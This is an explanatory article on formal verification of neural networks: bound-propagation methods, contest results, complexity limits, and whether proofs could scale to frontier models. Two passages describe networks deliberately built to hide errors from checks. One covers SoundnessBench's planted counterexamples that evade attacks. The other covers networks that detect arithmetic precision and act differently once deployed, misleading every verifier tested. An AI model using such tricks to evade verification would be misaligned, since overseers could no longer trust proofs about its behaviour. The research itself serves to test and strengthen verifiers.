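# Could neural network verification reach the scale of frontier AI models?

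## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why does size matter?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. It borrows its aims and many of its tools from formal verification, the older practice of proving that a chip design or a program meets its requirements. Since 2020, researchers have run a yearly contest for verification programs, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The networks in the contest classify images, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and estimate how long a mechanical part will last, and they are small by the standards of current AI. It is an open question whether the same methods could ever cover the largest AI models, and some proposals for safe AI assume that they could not.

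### Networks, parameters and frontier models

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. It computes the output through layers of simple arithmetic. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to each sum. One common rule, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the parameters using examples. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of parameters. Verification begins after training, when θ is fixed, so the network can be written as f(x).

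Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (fragments of words, or patches of an image), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's numbers by mixing in those of other tokens, in proportions that depend on the input.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The term refers to ability and only indirectly to size. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold for parameters or training compute. In practice these models are enormous. The largest with public weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, has trillions of them.

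### Proof and test

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, put the verification problem in one line:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

X is the set of inputs the claim covers, and ψ is the condition the output must satisfy. Together they form the specification, which someone must write in a formal language before a verifier can start. Any x in X that violates ψ is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the claim false. In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample and prove the property if they can show that none exists.

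Suppose a neural network sorts small colour photographs into ten classes and correctly labels a photograph of a cat. The photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the input x₀ is a list of 3,072 numbers. Let X contain every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 2/255, which is two steps on the 256-step scale that image files normally use. A person would hardly notice the change. The margin m(x) is the score for "cat" minus the highest score among the other nine classes. The property to verify is that m(x) > 0 for every x in X, so that no change within the limit stops the network from answering "cat". Researchers call this local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input.

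An engineer could test this property by trying altered images. Random changes are a weak test. An adversarial attack is better because it uses the network's gradients to find changes that push it towards a wrong answer. But each trial checks only one image, and with five permitted settings for each of 3,072 colour values, there are about 10 to the power 2,147 possible images. A proof covers them all at once because it is based on how f behaves over the whole of X.

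*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show the difference for a classifier of this kind trained for robustness. The classifier labels 83.54 percent of 10,000 test images correctly, which is what an ordinary accuracy test would report. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, proved local robustness for 66.04 percent of the images. On another 6.58 percent, it reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer. That leaves about 11 percent that the classifier labels correctly as they are but incorrectly after some barely visible change.

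A determined attack would have found many of those failures, but even a strong attack is not as good as a proof. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks towards two conflicting goals: to misclassify certain altered inputs chosen in advance, and to resist attack on everything else. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could still find the planted error, which left 26 networks with 206 counterexamples that the attacks had missed. These networks are artificial, and nobody knows how often ordinary training leaves errors this well hidden, but they show that attacks can find nothing even when a network fails somewhere inside X.

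Local robustness is the most widely studied property, but there are others. One of the oldest benchmarks in the contest uses networks that take five numbers describing an aircraft's state and recommend which way it should turn. Their specifications cover whole ranges of flight situations rather than small changes to one recorded example. Another benchmark uses networks that help a database estimate the size of a query's result. One property to verify there is monotonicity, which means that a larger input must give a larger output.

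### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Szász and colleagues point out that a program which searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none will be right about every true property. It is still useless as a verifier, because it will also answer "true" about false properties whose counterexamples it missed, so its answer is not a proof. The scoring rules of VNN-COMP reflect the same priority. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

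A complete verifier is a sound verifier that, given enough time, always either proves the property or produces a counterexample. The time needed can be impractical, as the 6.58 percent of undecided images suggests. An incomplete verifier is also sound and usually runs much faster, but it may answer "unknown". That answer means the method was too coarse to decide, and it is not evidence against the property.

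Ladner and colleagues give a rough idea of how much completeness helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in 2026, tries an attack, then one round of incomplete proof, and stops if neither succeeds. It proved 544 properties in the contest's main track, while α,β-CROWN, which goes on to split hard cases into easier ones, proved 1,982. Part of the gap arises because the organisers counted SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on 24.

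These definitions describe a verifier's mathematics, but the program that implements it can have bugs. In the 2023 contest, one team reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of small transformers, and no rival could produce a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how the tool used an outside solver. Cases like this were the reason for planting counterexamples, which Zhou and colleagues used to catch false proofs from three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. In the 2026 round, the organisers still marked at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the thirteen tools, though some of these answers were bad counterexamples rather than false proofs.

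A computer running a network may also not compute the function f exactly. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order and precision of the arithmetic can alter the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in one common number format and 0 in a shorter one. Szász and colleagues used this to build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier in the experiment could be misled about how these networks would act once deployed. Someone has to design a network to do this on purpose, and in honestly made networks the discrepancy is mostly rounding. Still, a proof about f applies to a running system only if the verifier has taken that system's arithmetic into account.

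A weaker kind of result, the probabilistic guarantee, states that a property holds with at least some probability, or with some statistical confidence, rather than for all inputs. NNV, another entrant in the contest, offers one through conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets its error margins from sampled data. Ladner and colleagues note that this approach works better on large networks and large inputs. But it cannot rule out rare exceptions, and how much that matters depends on whether anyone is searching for them.

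### Why size matters

Neural network verification tools work on networks far smaller than frontier models. The largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million parameters. Some AI safety proposals take this gap as a premise. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI should run only if it carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets requirements set by people. They expect that the systems that pass will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification. Instead, they would train neural networks and then use AI to rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary program code, which can be formally verified. If verifiers could handle the largest networks directly, there would be less reason to convert them to code first.

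Even among small networks, a larger one can be harder to verify. The classifier with 66.04 percent of its test images proved robust has a wider version, with the same layout but more units in each layer. The wider network is more accurate, at 85.37 percent, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60.28 percent of the images and ran out of time on 14.33 percent. The narrower network is therefore robust on between 66 and 73 percent of the test set and the wider one on between 60 and 75 percent, so either could be the more robust. The difficulty also depends on how a network was trained. On a second pair of networks, trained to withstand changes four times as large, the extra width made almost no difference, and the verifier left only about 1.3 percent of images undecided for each network. Those networks are also much less accurate, at around 57 percent.

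Whether verification could reach frontier models is three separate questions. Can a computer carry out the calculation at that size? Will the resulting bounds, the guaranteed lower and upper limits on the network's outputs, be tight enough to prove anything? Is there a property worth proving?

Memory and time determine whether the calculation can be done. The standard tools need a network's weights, along with large tables of their own, to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried a network with one very wide layer, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes, and found that verifying it needed almost 27. When they split the work across two processors, each needed half as much. Money and engineering can therefore solve the memory problem at least partly. Running time is harder to reduce for a complete verifier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes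 that the problem is NP-hard in general, though it also credits recent verifiers with rapid gains. NP-hardness means that, in the worst cases, the running time of every known method grows extremely fast as the network gets larger.

Bounds also need to be tight, because a calculation can finish and be sound but still prove nothing. The same split across two processors forced Vorobyov and Ilyushin to use cruder estimates inside the network. On a shallow network, the bounds matched those from a single processor to within a ten-millionth. On the deepest network they tried, which is tiny by modern standards, one bound was off by 792. The bounds were still sound, because the true outputs lay within them. But proving that the cat's margin is above −792 isn't useful when the property requires it to be above zero. A second method, which splits only the storage of the weights, reproduced the original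 bounds exactly but saved less memory. Any report that a verifier has "run on" a very large model therefore also needs to state how wide the bounds were.

Local robustness is easy to state but covers little. Each of the 10,000 proofs attempted for the cat classifier concerns only the near neighbourhood of one photograph, and none applies to a photograph that someone takes tomorrow. For a frontier model, it isn't obvious what X should contain, let alone which formula would separate a harmful answer from a harmless one. Tegmark and Omohundro treat writing the specification as a separate step, to be done by people with AI assistance. They suggest starting with requirements much easier to state than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Faster processors and tighter bounds don't help with writing the specification, and a proof about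 ordinary code needs one just as much as a proof about a network does.

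## How do bound-propagation verifiers work, and what does a proof cost?

The leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, rely on bound propagation. They compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's values, layer by layer, for all the inputs in X at once. For the cat classifier, a lower limit above zero on the margin completes the proof. Bound propagation is fast, but its limits are often too loose to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, a procedure called branch and bound. A proof takes roughly the time needed to bound one case multiplied by the number of cases. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives this product as the upper limit on the running time of its own branch-and-bound algorithm for measuring how much each input contributed to a network's answer.

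A network small enough to work through by hand can show what each method does. It has one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = 3h₁ − 4h₂

When x is zero or less, both hidden units output 0, so y = 0. Between 0 and ½ only the first unit is on, and y = 3x climbs to 1.5. Between ½ and 1 both units are on, and y = 3x − 4(2x − 1) = 4 − 5x falls to −1. The true range of y is therefore −1 to 1.5. Suppose the property to prove is that y > −1.5 for every x in the input range. The property holds, but a verifier can't trace the curve piece by piece in a network with thousands of inputs, so it has to work with bounds.

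### Interval bounds

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every number that enters a layer. If the layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, its smallest possible output combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights:

new l = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new u = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

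Here W⁺ is W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example, the sum entering the first unit lies between −1 and 1, and the sum entering the second between −3 and 1. After the ReLUs, both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 3·0 − 4·1 = −4 and 3·1 − 4·0 = 3. These bounds are sound, but −4 is far below −1.5, so the method can only return "unknown".

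The value −4 would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, which can't happen because h₁ = 0 requires x to be zero or less and h₂ = 1 requires x to be 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on x. The error compounds from layer to layer, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the width of the bounds can grow exponentially with depth. Interval arithmetic was the cruder estimate that put one bound off by 792 in their two-processor experiment.

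### Straight lines through the network

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit by linear functions of the input x instead of by two numbers. This preserves information about how the units depend on the input.

ReLU makes this difficult because its graph has a bend at zero. Let z be the sum entering a unit, with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU leaves z unchanged. If u is at most zero, the output is always 0. In both cases the unit is stable, and a straight line describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

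αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on y, it replaces each hidden unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one with a negative coefficient with its upper line. It then substitutes in the formula for the layer below, and repeats these steps until only the inputs remain. This leaves a linear function, which is easy to minimise over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the result smaller.

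In the example, h₁ has the coefficient 3, and its lower line is x, because l = −1 and u = 1 give α = 1. The coefficient of h₂ is −4, so CROWN uses its upper line. With l = −3 and u = 1, that line is (z + 3)/4, and z = 2x − 1 turns it into ½x + ½. The result is

y ≥ 3x − 4(½x + ½) = x − 2.

The smallest value of x − 2 is −3, at x = −1. This is tighter than the interval bound of −4 because the x terms from the two units partly cancel before the minimisation. The upper bound on y is still 3.

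Zhang and colleagues' rule for α is a rule of thumb. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for the best one. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses gradients for this search, much as training uses them to adjust weights, and the method is now known as α-CROWN. In the example, the lower bound on y is 3αx − 2x − 2, and setting α = ⅔ cancels the x terms, leaving y ≥ −2. The search can stop at any step and still give a sound bound, but each step runs the whole backward pass again, as LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

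The property needs a bound above −1.5, so −2 still isn't enough. No other slope would help.

### Splitting a unit

Branch and bound removes the approximation from one unstable unit at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one for the inputs that turn the unit on and one for the inputs that turn it off. In each case, the unit's activation function is a straight line, so it needs no approximation.

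The verifier can split on whether the second unit is on or off. When it is on, h₂ = 2x − 1, and setting α = 1 for the first unit gives y ≥ 3x − 4(2x − 1) = 4 − 5x, which is never below −1. When the second unit is off, y = 3h₁, and setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0. The two cases cover every x, so y ≥ −1. This bound is the true minimum, and a single split is enough to prove the property.

Splitting the first unit instead works less well. When that unit is on, h₁ = x exactly, and the bound is again x − 2. Its minimum over the full input range is −3, at x = −1, even though this case covers only x ≥ 0. Here we could easily restrict the input range to match. In a deep network, the condition usually applies to a sum several layers above the input, and plain CROWN cannot use it.

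β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, adds the condition to the bound as a penalty. For a number β ≥ 0, it replaces x − 2 with x − 2 − βx. Since βx is never negative when x ≥ 0, the subtraction can only lower the expression within the case, so the bound remains sound. Setting β = 1 cancels x and gives −2. When the first unit is off, the bound is −2x − 2, and adding 2x also gives −2. The program searches for the best β by the same gradient method that it uses for α.

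So splitting the first unit leaves the bound at −2, and the proof would need a further split. The number of splits therefore depends heavily on which units are chosen. Wang and colleagues compared two rules for choosing them on small image classifiers. One quickly estimates how much each split would help. The other tries bound propagation on the most promising candidates from that estimate before choosing. On the benchmark's base network, the quick rule led to an average of about 510,000 cases per property, and the more careful rule to about 208,000.

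The β terms also expose impossible cases. In the example, the first unit can't be off while the second is on, since x can't be both negative and at least ½. If the program bounds that combination, it can raise the lower bound without limit by increasing the two β values, which proves the case is empty. Wang and colleagues show that this makes the method complete. Once the program has split every unstable unit, the network is linear in each remaining case, and the bound is exact.

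### Why graphics processors suit the method

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers passed each case to a linear programming solver, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. These solvers give tight bounds but are hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU). Bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently. Because all the cases share the same weights and differ only in their split conditions, slopes and β values, the verifier can stack thousands of them into one batch and bound them together. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library behind α,β-CROWN can process hundreds of thousands of unsolved cases in a single pass.

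In Wang and colleagues' comparison on the base network, β-CROWN examined about 5,000 times as many cases per second as an older verifier that used a linear programming solver and the same rule for choosing splits. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per property in an average of 226 seconds, while the older verifier examined about 1,000 in 2,368 seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because the older figures come from other researchers' machines and the averages include properties on which a verifier ran out of time. But the share of properties left undecided after an hour also fell, from 36 percent to 6 percent.

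In this benchmark, β-CROWN's bounds were looser than the older program's, so it had to examine hundreds of times as many cases, but it computed each bound so quickly that it still finished in about a tenth of the time.

### What one round of bounds costs

In a network with L layers of h units each, every layer has h² weights, so running the network once (a forward pass) takes about L·h² multiplications.

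A backward pass for a single unit in layer k carries one row of h coefficients down through k layers, at a cost of about k·h². For an output, this is about the same as a forward pass. But CROWN can't draw its two lines for a hidden unit until it knows that unit's l and u. To get good values, it runs a separate backward pass for each unit in the layer, which costs h times k·h², or k·h³. Adding this up over all the layers gives

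h³(1 + 2 + … + L) ≈ ½L²h³.

Apart from the factor of one half, this matches the L²h³ that Zhang and colleagues derive. It is L·h times the computation needed for a forward pass, because each of the network's L·h units needs its own backward pass.

For a network with 100 layers of 10,000 units, a forward pass takes 10 billion multiplications, and a full round of CROWN takes about a million times as many. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ multiplications a second could do the arithmetic in under two minutes, so a single round is computationally heavy but feasible, at least for a plain network of this kind.

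Verifiers can reduce the computation by running fewer backward passes. LeCates and Wu first compute interval bounds for every unit, then run backward passes only for the units that those bounds leave unstable. CROWN-IBP goes further and avoids most of the computation by using interval bounds for all the hidden units and running one backward pass from the output. However, this gives the hidden units wider ranges and makes the final bound looser.

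A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. α-CROWN can choose a different slope for every pair of units in which one helps to bound the other. For a network with L layers of h units, Wang and colleagues count about L²h² slopes, which is L times the number of weights. They cut this to about L²h by making all the units in a layer share their slopes. Even so, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes took up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, which limits how much a verifier gains from spreading the weights over several GPUs.

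Branch and bound repeats the bound computation for every case, so the total work grows with the number of cases. Recomputing the range of every hidden unit would take L²h³ operations per case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing programs instead compute these ranges once at the start and keep them fixed. Each case then needs only backward passes from the output, which take about L·h² operations each. Keeping the ranges fixed makes the bounds looser, so the program has to check more cases.

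### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split replaces one case with two, so if the bounds are too loose until the program has split d units in a row, it may have to examine 2ᵈ cases. A network with n unstable units can require 2ⁿ cases, and larger networks tend to have more unstable units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty isn't limited to one algorithm. NP-complete means that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed counterexample is easy to check.

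The proof converts logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. A network can evaluate all the clauses and add up the results, with extra units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. Its output reaches the total number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any network's output reaches a given value could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which nobody knows how to do.

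The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks aren't built from logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues also ran their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. A network of that size could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex proved one property for 41 of the networks, with about 37,000 splits and less than three hours per network. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

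Attempts to prove the same property timed out on the remaining four networks, even though they have the same size and design. Another property, about an intruder directly ahead, needed only about 570 splits per network. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. NP-completeness means we can't realistically expect a method that is fast on every network, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network, however large, is too hard to verify.

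### The convex relaxation barrier

A second theoretical limit explains why α-CROWN could not tighten its bound past −2 in the example. For an unstable unit, a line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph forms a triangle with the graph. This triangle is the smallest convex shape (one without dents) that contains the graph. Bounding methods that treat each unit separately allow the unit's output to lie anywhere in this triangle or in a larger shape.

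*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) brought all but one of the fast verifiers of the time into a single framework and proved that no method in it can beat the bound that comes from using the best convex shape for each layer. For ReLU networks, that shape is the triangle for each unit. In the example, the two triangles allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = ½ at x = 0, which gives y = −2. The real network never produces that combination, but no method that handles the units one at a time can exclude it.

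Salman and colleagues then computed the best possible bound within the framework for a range of small networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster. One of these networks was a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to resist attack. An exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that between 16 and 34 percent of the test images were misclassified or could be after a small change. A fast verifier could guarantee only that the figure was at most 71 percent. The best possible convex bound lowered this to 62 percent, leaving most of the gap. But the barrier matters much less for some networks. For a classifier of the same size trained to minimise a convex bound of this kind, the best bound was 17.2 percent and the exact figure was 14.5 percent.

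Branch and bound overcomes the barrier because every split replaces a triangle with straight lines. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional digit classifier. Plain CROWN proved robustness for 15.8 percent of the images. PRIMA, a method that bounds groups of units together, reached 59.8 percent. β-CROWN reached 72.7 percent in about 7 seconds per image, close to the upper limit of 73.2 percent that attacks established for any verifier. On other networks in the same comparison, β-CROWN remained ten points or more below this limit.

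A verifier can also pass the barrier without splitting, by adding constraints that connect several units. In the example, h₂ can never exceed h₁, because 2x − 1 is at most x whenever x is at most 1. So y = 3h₁ − 4h₂ is at least 3h₂ − 4h₂ = −h₂, and since h₂ is at most 1, y ≥ −1. This one extra inequality replaces the split. Researchers call such inequalities cutting planes, because they cut away combinations that the triangles allow but the network can't produce.

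Finding useful cuts without too much computation is difficult. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which can include any cutting plane in bound propagation on a GPU. But it gets its cuts from a general-purpose solver for mixed integer programming, which handles linear problems with some yes-or-no variables. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search itself. If the program has already proved the property for every input that turns one unit on and another off, no counterexample can have that combination. The program can then exclude that combination from the rest of the search, including parts that never split those two units. These cuts allowed BICCOS to handle benchmarks that were too large for earlier cut-based methods.

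*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes another way past the barrier. Its method still considers one unit at a time, but it uses the range of each input to that unit instead of only the range of their sum. The resulting shape is tighter than the triangle, and a fast algorithm based on it beat the best bound that the barrier allows. The paper also notes that finding the tightest convex shape for an entire network is as hard as the original verification problem. Verifiers can therefore move past the barrier gradually, but computing that tightest shape would bring back the worst-case difficulty that Katz and colleagues identified.

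The shape of the input set X makes some properties harder to prove. Local robustness usually limits the change to each pixel separately, so X is a box. Another common definition limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so X is a ball. Bound propagation normally encloses the ball in a box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a colour photograph with 3,072 values, that factor is about 55, so the verifier is trying to prove something much stronger than the original property.

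*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that can represent how the units vary together. Used on its own, semidefinite programming takes time that grows with the cube of the number of units, and it becomes impractical above about 10,000 units. SDP-CROWN uses the theory of semidefinite programming to derive a better linear bound for the ball, which adds one adjustable number per layer to ordinary bound propagation. On a classifier with 2.47 million parameters, it proved robustness for 63.5 percent of the images, compared with 2.5 percent for α-CROWN, 5 percent for β-CROWN and 6 percent for BICCOS.

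The improvement is large partly because the older methods did so badly. A crude baseline, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change, had already reached 47.5 percent in almost no time. SDP-CROWN's advantage also applies to balls, since for boxes the usual lines are already close to the best possible for a method that treats each unit separately. Still, the result shows that a verifier may fail on a large network because of a fixable mismatch between the method and the property, rather than because of the network's size.

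*Clip-and-Verify* updates the ranges of hidden units' inputs, which programs otherwise keep fixed during branch and bound. In the example, splitting the first unit gained nothing because the program kept using the original range of −3 to 1 for the sum entering the second unit. But when x ≥ 0, that sum lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line for h₂ is x and the bound becomes y ≥ 3x − 4x = −x, which is at least −1. When x < 0, the sum is below −1, so the second unit is off and y = 0. With these updated ranges, the same split proves the property.

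Zhou and colleagues get this benefit without repeating the backward passes. They use each condition to trim the input box, then re-evaluate the hidden units' stored linear bounds over the smaller box. On one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full update. On some benchmarks, the method removed up to 96 percent of the cases, a 25-fold reduction. But each further split can double the number of cases, so five more splits in a row could cancel out that reduction.

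### Rounding errors

All of these bounds are derived for exact real numbers, but a verifier normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision, so each operation can introduce a small error. If the exact lower bound on a margin is −0.0000001 and the computed one is +0.0000001, the verifier will report a proof even though the exact bound doesn't provide one.

When a bound passes its target by a wide margin, as −1 passes −1.5 in the example, rounding makes no practical difference. But branch and bound stops working on a case as soon as its bound passes the target, so some cases may pass by very little. A proof may depend on hundreds of thousands of cases, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

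Exact fractions would remove the problem, but Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic usually takes at least ten times as long. They tried four general-purpose logic solvers on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours each. Two solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. They attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLU. Reluplex used floating-point numbers. It measured the accumulated error at intervals and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

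A safeguard that takes less computation is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that errors can only widen the bounds. Few of the leading tools offer such a guarantee. LeCates and Wu state that their program and the existing state-of-the-art verifiers are sound only if one ignores floating-point rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces each team's description of its tool. The team behind PyRAT, which came third, says its tool maintains floating-point soundness. α,β-CROWN, which came first, can run with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't account for them.

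Even if a verifier rounds carefully, its proof doesn't cover rounding errors in the deployed network, which Szász and colleagues exploited. To cover them, the verifier would have to allow for every such error the deployed network could make, which would widen the bounds at each layer and make some proofs harder to complete.

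## Are verifiers catching up with frontier models?

Measured by network size, verifiers are falling further behind frontier models. The largest network in the VNN-COMP verification contest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was added in 2022 and was still the largest entry in 2025 and 2026, while the largest models with public weights have passed 2 trillion parameters. But contest entrants work with one modest machine and a few hours per benchmark, and parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

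### Network sizes in the contest

The table below gives α,β-CROWN's results from the 2025 contest. The sizes and results come from Kaulen and colleagues. The year is when the networks or the benchmark first appeared, and "inputs" means how many numbers can vary within X.

| Year | Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
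| 2022 | VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| 2022 | CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| 2023 | cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| 2023 | ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| 2024 | LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |

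α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 properties, 17 of them with proofs. Some properties allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values in the image. The totals combine these cases, so they don't show how many of the proofs cover the whole image. nnenum also proved 14 of the properties on a machine without a GPU, which would be surprising if most of them let the whole image vary. Single-pixel properties are easier to prove because most units in the network barely change, so few are unstable and the bounds stay tight.

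The contest also limits hardware and time. Each team chooses one of three rented machines: one with a 16-gigabyte GPU, one with a 24-gigabyte GPU, and one with 64 processor cores and no GPU. The time limits for all the properties in a benchmark can total at most six hours. These rules make the comparison fair, but they also mean the contest doesn't show how large a network someone could verify with a big budget.

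Verifiers have become much faster on networks of a fixed size. The first attempts on the ACAS Xu networks took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, nnenum, runs on CPUs, so GPUs can't fully explain the speedup. The VGG-16 network used in 2022 is four orders of magnitude larger than the ACAS Xu networks used in 2017, although neither was chosen to mark the limit of what was possible at the time. The largest size has not changed since 2022, and the progress has gone into settling more properties on small networks.

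The transformers in the contest are far smaller than VGG-16. The ViT benchmark has two transformers, one with two layers and one with three, and each layer has three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made them shallow and narrow. It also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers by their own spread, with batch normalisation, which uses a fixed rescaling once the network is trained and is therefore linear. The two networks classify about 60 and 62 percent of images correctly. The benchmark's 200 properties allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255, half the limit in the cat example, and α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them.

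The largest transformer in the contest that takes a whole image as its variable input has 76,000 parameters. Two other benchmarks may include larger transformers, but at most five input numbers vary in each. Kaulen and colleagues list a vision transformer among the components of LinearizeNN, which has 203,000 parameters. The cGAN benchmark also includes one, but the published size range covers all of the benchmark's networks rather than the transformer alone.

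### Why parameter counts mislead

A network's size does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every cGAN property but left more than a third of the ViT properties undecided, even though the largest cGAN network has about 900 times as many parameters as the ViT networks. One reason is that the input box X has five dimensions in the cGAN benchmark and 3,072 in the ViT benchmark. With five inputs, a verifier can cut the box into small pieces and bound each one. With 3,072 inputs, halving every side of the box once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

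The size of the permitted change also matters. The MetaRoom benchmark has image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, and the verifier PyRAT proved 97 of its 100 properties. These properties cover camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres or rotations of 0.00025 degrees, so the proofs offer little assurance about larger movements, such as when a robot bumps into a table.

Many of the contest's networks were also trained to be easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 classifiers, for example, were trained using CROWN's bounds, which pushes a network towards weights that give tight bounds. Developers train frontier models for capability and have no reason to make their bounds tight. A verifier that can handle a 138-million-parameter network trained for verification might not handle an ordinary network of the same size.

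The choice of properties also affects the success rates. For the ViT benchmark, the proposers removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample and every image that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. They then drew 100 of the rest at random for each network. The 62.5 percent success rate therefore applies to properties that are probably true but hard to prove, and α,β-CROWN would do better on ordinary verifiable images. For CIFAR-100, the proposers also removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, but they kept some with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools.

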